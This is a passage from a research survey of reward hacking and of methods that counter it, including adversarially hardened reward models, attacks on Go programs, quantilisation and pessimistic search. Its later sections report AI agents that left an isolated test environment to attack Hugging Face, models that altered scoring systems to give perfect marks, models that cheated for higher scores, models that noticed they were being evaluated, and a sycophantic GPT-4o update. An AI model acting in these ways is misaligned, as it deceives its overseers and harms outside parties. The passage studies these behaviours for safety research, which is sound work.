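Adv-RM's final test repeated the attack used in training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) instead tested each kind of training against several attacks. Three of the attacks searched for edits that would make an answer people had rejected outscore the one they had preferred. The search could try 256 edited versions at each of up to 512 steps. The fourth attack added an unrelated sentence to the preferred answer and succeeded if the score rose.

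The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against a reward model with 3 billion parameters.

| Trained against | Simple spelling and word edits | Word swaps guided by gradients | Word swaps proposed by a language model | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
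| Added sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Several attacks combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Combined training gave the best overall protection, but swaps proposed by a language model, which none of the training used, still succeeded at least 96% of the time. Training against one attack could also increase vulnerability to another. In rerankers, which order search results by relevance, training against added sentences raised the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 97.9% to 100%.

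Tamber and colleagues warn that a small attack budget can make a model look more robust than it is. Swaps proposed by a language model needed 49 steps on average against the original reward model and 83 against the one with combined training. A search that stopped early would probably have counted many of the slower attacks as failures.

They also trained chatbots against the hardened reward models, with a KL penalty. These chatbots drifted less from the reference model than those trained with the ordinary reward model, but that does not by itself mean less exploitation, because a policy also drifts less if the reward model offers less to gain. A language model's comparisons of the chatbots' answers are better evidence. With the weaker KL penalty, it preferred the chatbot trained with the moderately hardened reward model in 46% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model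 in 43%. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46% and 40%. These gains are statistically significant but small, and the judge could also make errors.

### Correcting one known bias

A developer who knows that a reward model favours long answers can subtract a penalty for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what else this penalty changes. They trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot on a reward model's score minus 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each penalty.

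| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the chatbot expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for separating right answers from wrong | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, training had left confidence and open-ended accuracy at their initial levels, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence, plausibly because shorter answers have less room for caveats and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. But the experiment does not separate this effect from any direct harm from brevity, and a large penalty may have been a bad objective.

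A correction can also look successful because of how developers measure it. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method for removing the correlation between score and length. Across all answers in a standard test set, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four leading reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and three had a stronger length bias than before the correction. The correlation within prompts is the one that affects best-of-n, which chooses among answers to a single prompt.

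Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or removes useful information, even if the true value of every test answer is known. Their proof keeps the reward model and test answers the same but changes the reference policy, which changes the trained policy. The same correction can therefore help in one case and do harm in another while every test score stays the same.

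Developers therefore need to optimise a policy with and without the correction, then compare the true value and other features of the outputs. Even this comparison can rule out a shift only to the features they measure. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to show success by this standard.

### Training a world model against its exploiter

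For world models, the real environment can supply the missing labels. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose choosing the world model M̂ that achieves

the minimum over M̂ of the maximum over π of |V(π, M) − V(π, M̂)|,

where V(π, M) is the real value of policy π and V(π, M̂) is its predicted value. This protects against the policy whose value the model misjudges most.

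Checking every policy is impractical, so a second network estimates how far the world model's predicted next states are from the real ones. This estimated error is the reward for a data-collecting policy, which therefore seeks situations that the model predicts badly. The world model then trains on what happens in those situations in the real environment, and the cycle repeats. Agrawal and colleagues' adversarial training, by contrast, only perturbs transitions already in the data.

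Dann and colleagues prove that the largest gap in value is at most a constant times the largest total prediction error that any policy can accumulate. They describe finding the worst policy and finding the largest error as equivalent problems, but the theorem gives only an upper bound. A policy may accumulate large errors about details that don't affect its performance.

In simulations of five mechanical systems, the method reduced prediction error in difficult regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. Some of this gain may have come simply from collecting more data in those regions, because the comparison model had trained only on initial data that under-represented them. A second experiment was fairer because both methods collected data for one million steps in the environment, with the comparison method using a policy that sought ordinary task reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies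 entirely inside each finished world model. Policies trained in the hardened models performed nearly optimally on all four tasks, while those trained in the ordinary models failed on three. Because the new policies had not taken part in the hardening, they tested whether a fresh search would exploit the model.

Dann and colleagues suggest using the same scheme for reward models, but did not test it. Developers would train a policy against the current reward model, ask people to correct its outputs, retrain the reward model and repeat, much as Christiano and colleagues did with fresh comparisons. People would have to judge every new batch of answers, and their mistakes would enter the training data.

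### Attempts to harden Go programs

Go is an unusually good setting for hardening a model because the rules determine who has won, a limited number of legal moves are available each turn, and the best programs already play far better than people. KataGo uses a neural network to evaluate positions and a tree search to choose moves, so an opponent can win by steering it into positions that the network evaluates incorrectly.

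*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes the best-known weakness of the Go program KataGo. An attacker leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, and KataGo does not detect that the attacker can capture the ring. One of the researchers learned to beat several superhuman programs this way without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first came from KataGo's developer, who had started a small share of its training games from ring positions. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training the program against the latest attacker, then training a new attacker against the improved program. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design was causing the vulnerability.

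KataGo's additional training stopped the original attacker completely. The program that went through nine rounds also beat nearly all the earlier attackers in most games. The researchers then trained new attackers, with the following results. "Visits" measures how much the program searches before each move, and KataGo needs only about 64 to play at a superhuman level.

| Hardened program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
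|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Program after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
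| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack with the two stones was new. It led KataGo to give them away for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing. Most other successful attacks were variations on the ring. People could barely tell some of these variations apart and could defend against one as easily as another, but the network did not apply what it had learned from one variation to others.

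More search by the program reduced some attackers' success. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the December 2023 ring attacker's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. But the program's May 2024 version still lost most of its games to the next attacker, even though it had trained on examples from the ring attacker and the gift attacker.

### Whether exploits can become too costly to find

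The main objection to this training is that each round removes only the errors that somebody found. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took little computing power, but over their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defence. The reply is that hardening can still succeed if the remaining errors take too much computing power to find.

Whether hardening works depends largely on how far each correction generalises. Suppose a reward model overrates 10,000 kinds of bad answer, each making up one candidate in ten million. A developer examines a million random candidates and permanently corrects every kind that appears. This removes about 950 kinds and lowers the chance that a best-of-1,000 search will draw an overrated answer only from 63% to 60%. If each correction also fixed 99 related kinds, the same effort would almost certainly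 remove all 10,000.

The Go results are closer to the pessimistic case, since training against one ring often failed to protect against another. They also partly support the reply. After the equivalent of about 1,400 days of training on one graphics processor, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had won 97% against unhardened KataGo at that setting. But the last attacker in the series did much better, and its total training used only 26% as much computing power as the program's. An exploit may also be easy to reuse once somebody has found it, since a human expert reproduced several of the new attacks by hand.

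A reward model used for one training run may face less pressure than a Go program facing a dedicated attacker. It needs to resist exploitation only until the run ends, so delaying exploitation can be enough. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary policy run took 192 GPU-hours. Two rounds of hardening, which found and corrected the reward model's errors, added 448 GPU-hours, more than twice as much as the ordinary run.

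A planner in regular use has no such end point. If only one kind of overrated plan remained, and it made up one in ten million candidates, a planner drawing 1,000 random candidates per search would have a 0.01% chance of encountering it in any one search. Over 10,000 searches, the chance of encountering it at least once would be 63%.

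## Trials of methods that restrain the search

Hardening an evaluator still leaves some inputs that it overrates, and a long enough search will find them. Designers can also restrain the search by keeping it close to outputs they already trust, such as human demonstrations or a language model's answers before reinforcement learning.

### Picking at random from the top 1%

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. A quantiliser ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests a distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. With q = 1 the quantiliser imitates people, and as q shrinks it becomes more like a maximiser.

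Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. Then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as probable as it is under the trusted distribution, so expected harm also grows by at most a factor of 1/q. With q = 0.01, expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution, however wrong the score is.

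In the earlier junk example, one candidate in 10,000 scores +10 but has a true value of −5, and the evaluator scores all the others correctly. With q = 0.01, junk is always in the top 1%, so it makes up 1% of the quantiliser's choices. The evaluator overrates junk by 15 points. This error averages 0.0015 points over the trusted distribution and 0.15 points over the quantiliser's choices. Those choices score 2.74 on average, so their average true value is 2.59.

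| q | Share of junk | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | +1.7 |
| 0.01 | 1% | +2.6 |
| 0.001 | 10% | +2.6 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | −5.0 |

The designer sets q separately from the number of candidates. Choosing randomly from the top 10,000 of a million candidates carries about the same risk as choosing randomly from the top 10 of 1,000, whereas best-of-n with a million candidates would almost certainly return a worthless one.

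Quantilisation also makes ordinary testing more informative. A developer who finds no junk among 30,000 random candidates can be about 95% confident that junk makes up less than one in 10,000 of the trusted distribution, and so less than 1% of the quantiliser's choices at q = 0.01. A KL penalty gives no such assurance, because it limits only an average. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy produced extreme outputs ten million times as often as the reference model did, with a KL divergence of only 0.15.

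The limit applies only to a single choice. Suppose that a disaster requires ten unusual actions in a row, each of which a person would take 1% of the time. If each scored highest at its step, a quantiliser that chose them separately with q = 0.01 would take all ten. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilising over whole plans would restore the limit, but the designer would then need a trusted distribution over them.

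### Unmeasured harms and three games

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out which errors the guarantee covers. He divides an action's true value into its score and an implicit part that the score omits. Suppose that the implicit part is never positive and averages −k over people's demonstrations. Then

average true value of the choices ≥ average score of the choices − k/q.

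The junk example meets this condition with k = 0.0015. The guarantee disappears if the score can also underrate actions without limit, because people's actions might then include some with enormous unmeasured benefits and others with equally large unmeasured harms. These would cancel out on average, but a quantiliser could favour the harmful actions, so only exact imitation has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilisers on three games with misleading scores. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but scored points for moving right, so an agent trained on the score stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and the agent leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, an agent could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

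The quantilisers learned to imitate the highest-scoring share of recorded human games. In all three games they achieved more true reward than the agents trained on the score, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the guarantee applied. A quantiliser learns from fewer examples than plain imitation does, which may explain part of the gap. The top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

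### Scoring by a lower bound

A pessimistic search ranks candidates by a cautious estimate of their value, so an uncertain candidate needs a higher predicted value to be chosen. One way to make this estimate is to use an ensemble of models and subtract the disagreement between them from the predicted value.

In 2021 Brandon Trabucco and colleagues proposed conservative objective models, which build the caution into training. The method suits design problems such as choosing a protein sequence or a robot's shape from a fixed set of past measurements. Let f be the model and y the measured value of a design x. Training minimises

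the average of (f(x) − y)² + α × (the average of f(x′) − the average of f(x)),

where gradient ascent on f, starting from the measured designs, produces each x′. The first term fits the measurements, and the second lowers the scores of designs that a search would find. Unlike adversarial training, the method doesn't need a label for x′, because it presumes that the model overrates such designs. The cost is that it also lowers the scores of new designs that are truly better. A larger α gives more protection but keeps the search closer to known designs.

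Pessimism can also operate after training, when a program chooses among a language model's answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this case. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers. Coverage, C, measures how much more often an ideal policy gives its answers than the reference model does. If the ideal policy always gives one answer that the reference gives 1% of the time, C is 100. With a highest possible reward of R, best-of-n falls short of the ideal policy by at most a constant times

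R × C × log(R/ε)/n + √n × ε.

Adding candidates shrinks the first term, because they are more likely to include a good answer, but increases the second, because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one. Even with the best choice of n, the upper bound on the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better in general.

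Their alternative gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (score(y) − λ)/β),

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, β sets the strength of the restraint and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To apply this, a program draws a batch of answers, scores them and calculates λ. It then goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. The resulting policy maximises the average score minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² over the reference model's answers. Squaring makes a large increase in any answer's probability expensive. With a well-chosen β, the shortfall is at most a constant times √C × ε, which is the best that any method can guarantee.

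Under the chi-squared penalty, the probability of an answer grows in proportion to its score above λ, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the junk example, the chi-squared penalty gives an average true value of +2.1 with β = 0.02 and stays above +1.2 for any β between 0.006 and 0.4. No coefficient on a KL penalty gives more than about +0.4. But β still matters, since at 0.001 junk makes up 69% of the output and the average true value is −2.4. Best-of-n with the ideal 400 candidates does better than either penalty, at +2.7, so the chi-squared method's advantage here is that extra candidates do not ruin its results.

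Huang and colleagues compared it with best-of-8,192 on three sets of questions. The table shows the change in the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on elementary mathematics problems.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

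The method had a higher average than best-of-n in 8 of the 12 combinations of reward model and question set, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the method, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept n fixed at 8,192. They suspect that the gap was small because each answer was either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal in that situation.

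### Planning for the worst reward that fits

Skalse and colleagues had shown that almost every proxy can be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, over the states and actions of a starting policy. It says reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below the starting policy's.

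Let G be the gain in average proxy reward and T the gain in average true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

T ≥ (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²))/r.

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state. With r = 0.9, G = 1 and χ² = 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.43 standard deviations. If r is 0.6 instead, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula no longer rules out a fall in the true reward.

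For a chatbot that writes a single answer, comparing occupancy measures is the same as comparing the probabilities of answers. For an agent that takes many steps, comparing occupancy measures can give very different results from comparing action probabilities. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy in its actions, but the patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in actions alone failed to produce a better policy than the starting one.

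Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the occupancy penalty, and tested the method on five tasks whose proxy rewards left out something important. In traffic control, for example, the proxy rewarded average speed, so the unrestrained policy blocked the on-ramps to keep the motorway clear. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Starting policy | Proxy, no restraint | Proxy, occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
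|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking on every task. For the chatbot, it did slightly better than the usual KL penalty, which reached 16.81. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength for these results using the true reward, which a designer normally can't do. Only the chatbot's proxy was a learned reward model, so the other tasks are weaker evidence about learned evaluators.

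Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the policy against the worst reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. Solving for that worst reward gives the objective

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²),

which is also a lower bound on the true gain. In the example with r = 0.9, it raises the guarantee from 0.43 to 0.46.

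Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved better worst-case reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' method on the same kinds of task, and that its true reward remained competitive. But their method optimises worst-case reward, so it had an advantage on this measure. In the chatbot task, an ensemble of reward models improved true reward only slightly. Liu and colleagues also left out episodes in which a policy entered situations the starting policy never visited, and reported their frequency separately. In those situations the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be. Training the second network for longer made such visits rarer, but Liu and colleagues describe reliable handling of rare or unseen situations as an open problem.

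An assumption about which features make up the true reward can make the method less overcautious. A version that assumed the reward was a weighted sum of known features did best when that assumption was correct, but its performance declined when the test used features missing from its training.

Both methods depend on r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The junk example shows why estimating r from data is risky. A designer who checked 1,000 random candidates would probably see no junk and estimate a correlation of exactly 1, in which case the formulas would impose no restraint.

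### Knowing when to stop

The simplest restraint is to stop the search early. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that this worked as well as a KL penalty, but they could see where true value peaked because they had a gold model. The peak can't be found from the evaluator's own score, which usually keeps rising while true value falls.

A designer who knows r can use a lower bound instead. For quantilisers in the junk example, the lower bound from Laidlaw and colleagues' formula is highest at q = 0.03, where it guarantees a gain of about 1.5 points. The actual gain there is 2.2 points, about 0.6 less than the 2.8 points at the best possible setting.

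Another approach is to measure true value at low optimisation pressure and extrapolate. Suppose true value follows Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, α = 1 and β = 0.25. Exact measurements at d = 0.5 and d = 1 would give 0.4375 and 0.75, and correctly place the peak in true value at about 150 candidates. If the second measurement were 0.80 instead, the fitted formula would place the peak at about 60,000 candidates, where a third of the maximum gain has been lost. The extrapolation therefore needs very precise labels.

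The most direct signal comes from people comparing the current policy's outputs with an earlier version's. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the designer could distinguish a 45% preference for the newer outputs from an even split. Distinguishing a 49% preference would take about 10,000 comparisons. Rare disasters are harder to detect. If one output in 1,000 is disastrous, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none.

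One stopping point may also not suit every task. Huang and colleagues warn that the safe number of candidates may be impossible to know, especially for each prompt. On the Wall task, stopping every search at the best single round helped Tian and colleagues' planner less than the round-trip check did.

If people are already labelling current outputs, the designer can use those labels to retrain the evaluator and continue, as Christiano and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues estimate that the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of stages, so going from 8 stages to 16 helps no more than going from 1 to 2 but requires eight times as many new reward models.

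### What restraint gives up

All these methods need a reference distribution or an uncertainty estimate that remains valid for the inputs the search reaches. A quantiliser needs a distribution in which harm is rare. If that distribution comes from a learned model that imitates people imperfectly, it includes the model's errors. Occupancy penalties need an accurate estimate of how unusual a situation is, which is hardest to obtain for the most unusual situations. Open-ended work may have no suitable reference, since nobody has, for example, a large sample of safe plans for reorganising a hospital.

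Restraint excludes good solutions along with bad ones. If people would propose an excellent plan once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will choose it at most once in ten million. A better algorithm cannot remove this limitation in general. Huang and colleagues prove that any method falls short of the ideal policy by at least ¼ × √C × ε in some cases. If the ideal answer has a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference model (C = 10,000) and the reward model's typical error is 0.01 (ε = 0.01), the shortfall in such a case is at least 0.25, or a quarter of the scale if rewards run from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, and the reward model may happen to be right about the unusual answer. Carey shows that when unmeasured harms can be arbitrarily large, a strategy that ever takes an action absent from the demonstrations can perform arbitrarily badly.

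A designer can widen the search gradually by checking the restrained policy's outputs and then using that policy as the new reference. With q = 0.01, each round can make a plan at most 100 times as probable, so a plan that people would propose once in a billion attempts needs at least five rounds to become likely. The plan must rank in the top 1% in every round, and people have to judge increasingly unfamiliar outputs correctly.

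### Whether moderate optimisation is enough

Most uses arguably don't need an extreme search. If true values are normally distributed and the evaluator is perfect, the best of 100 candidates is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above. Searching a hundred times as many candidates adds only 1.4 standard deviations, so a designer who stops at 100 loses relatively little. But the gain depends on the distribution, and a search for a rare breakthrough could benefit far more from the later candidates.

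Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward, which allows a rough comparison with the occupancy penalty. The penalty achieved 84% of the improvement from true-reward training in traffic control and 86% in glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic task, perhaps because good pandemic policies differ too much from the starting policy. In the tomato task, the penalty did better than true-reward training, so true-reward training does not always find the best policy. The penalty strengths were chosen with knowledge of the true reward, so a designer without that knowledge would probably do worse.

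Boney and colleagues' experiments only partly support the reply. A planner that used their penalty for unfamiliar plans still outperformed the reactor's conventional controller, but the same penalty hindered robots that kept learning from experience.

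## Observations from developers' training runs and released models

Some companies that train language models no longer use a learned evaluator wherever an ordinary program can evaluate the output instead. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained this choice in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper about models that solve mathematics and programming problems by writing long chains of reasoning.

### DeepSeek's choice of rewards

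DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first of these models, by reinforcement learning with fixed rules as the reward. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For programming contest problems, the program compiled the model's code and ran it on test cases. A second rule, with equal weight, rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required tags.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks, whether they scored final answers or reasoning steps, because it had observed that policies could exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining a reward model, the remedy that had worked for Christiano and colleagues, would have required substantial computing power and complicated the training process.

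Over 10,400 training steps in which a program checked its answers, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A policy can therefore keep improving through a long training run with this kind of reward, although this result alone doesn't show how much worse a learned reward model would have done.

The training algorithm also limits the influence of any single score. For each question, the policy writes 16 answers, and the algorithm converts each answer's reward r into an advantage:

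A = (r − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If fifteen answers score 0 and one scores 1, that one has an advantage of about 3.9. It would have the same advantage if it scored 1,000, so an enormous overestimate affects an update no more than a modest one. But training would still reinforce the overrated answer whenever it appeared.

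The KL penalty probably did little to restrain R1-Zero. Its coefficient was only 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy. After the first replacement, the penalty no longer measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point.

### What a program can check

A program that compares final answers has no training data, so no input can lie outside it. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers in laboratory attacks on reward models would get no accuracy reward from such a program unless it contained the right answer.

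Such a program ignores how the model reached its answer. Wang and colleagues point out that this can encourage models to guess or fabricate their reasoning. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess earns the full reward 25% of the time. Code can also pass a small set of tests by returning the expected outputs without solving the general problem.

A programmer can usually find such a loophole by reading the test, and can then close it, but nobody can find a reward model's errors by reading its weights. Large training runs, however, use too many tests for people to read. Companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other AI models to set them up and monitor them, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), which relays reporting by *Fortune*. These monitoring models are learned evaluators, so they can make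 mistakes too.

The same article describes how the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors analysed an OpenAI test from July 2026 in which agents left their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. An agent that could not solve a task received the same failing grade whether it admitted this or the graders caught it cheating. Knox thought this grading was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

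Suppose that success earns 1, admitted failure earns 0 and detected cheating costs c. An agent that can't solve the task then gains on average from cheating if its chance of escaping detection exceeds

c/(1 + c).

Any chance is enough when c = 0, as in that test, but the chance has to exceed 80% when c = 4. However, a grade in a test doesn't train the model, so the grade could explain the attack only if the agents took it into account or had learned to cheat under similar scoring.

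### Agents that exploit tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that the company built after the attack. The agents had to break into a target system and retrieve a flag, a hidden piece of text that proves success. OpenAI selected some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the agents had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

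OpenAI penalises cheating that arises in other tasks during training, but it did not train Astra on exercises designed to resemble this test. The result is some evidence that the training against cheating generalised to this test, but it does not isolate the effect of the penalty because Astra differs from Sol in many other ways. Such a penalty also makes the cheating detector part of the reward, so a policy could raise its score by evading the detector.

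Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In simulated coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring became slightly more common over Astra's training, though this varied between datasets. These measurements make Astra's good behaviour in tests harder to interpret, but they don't show that it exploited a grader.

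In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found that cheating made its result for GPT-5.6 Sol impossible to interpret. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists two cases of tampering, in which the model altered a scoring system so that it always returned perfect scores.

The security company Gray Swan compared several developers' models on 25 scenarios that tested whether they would seek a high score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and controls their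 conclusions. The wide range of rates suggests that training a capable model doesn't inevitably produce this behaviour. But 25 scenarios are a small sample of what agents do, and the rates don't show which training choices caused the differences.

### Tasks that still need a learned judge

No simple program can check whether advice is kind or an explanation is clear. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, reinforcement learning researcher Emma Jordan says reward-based training is imperfectly suited to human reading preferences because they are subjective.

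Developers can sometimes use a crude rule in a reward instead of a judgement. The reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese, which made it hard to read. For the model's successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. When the company tested this reward on a smaller model, the language stayed consistent and mathematics results hardly changed, but programming results fell slightly.

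DeepSeek still used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. To train the helpfulness model, it used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of answers. V3 compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough difference. It also kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, to make the reward model less likely to favour long answers. It trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

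DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* shows a training run in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, falls. DeepSeek attributes this to biases or inaccuracies in the reward model.

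The curve resembles Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curves, but it is weaker evidence of overoptimisation because it measures a different ability from the one the reward model scored. The reward model was trained on questions that did not require complex reasoning, which Codeforces problems do require. The policy may have exploited errors in the reward model, or training for general helpfulness may have weakened the policy's programming ability even though the reward model scored helpfulness correctly. Human ratings of the policy's answers to general questions could help distinguish these explanations.

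DeepSeek's solution for R1 was to stop training early, which leaves the reward model's errors in place. According to Nature Asia (2025), the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* concludes that future research should focus on improving the reward process.

### Users' approval as a reward

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

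OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The model update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had not rated the new answers that the policy wrote during training, so a learned model presumably predicted the ratings, although OpenAI does not describe one.

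OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. As a simplified example, suppose the main signal takes one point off a flattering answer and each of three changes adds 0.4 points. Any two changes leave a net loss of 0.2 points, but all three produce a net gain of 0.2.

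OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both measured users' immediate approval, so a bias towards agreeable answers would improve both results.

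The update's answers were ordinary, readable text, so this was not an optimised anomaly. The new signal may have predicted users' ratings accurately. If so, the mistake was to treat a rating as a measure of an answer's true value, much like the fault in the five questions of Byrnes's imagined robot. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

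OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behavioural problems as reasons to block a release. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

### A reward that favoured goblins

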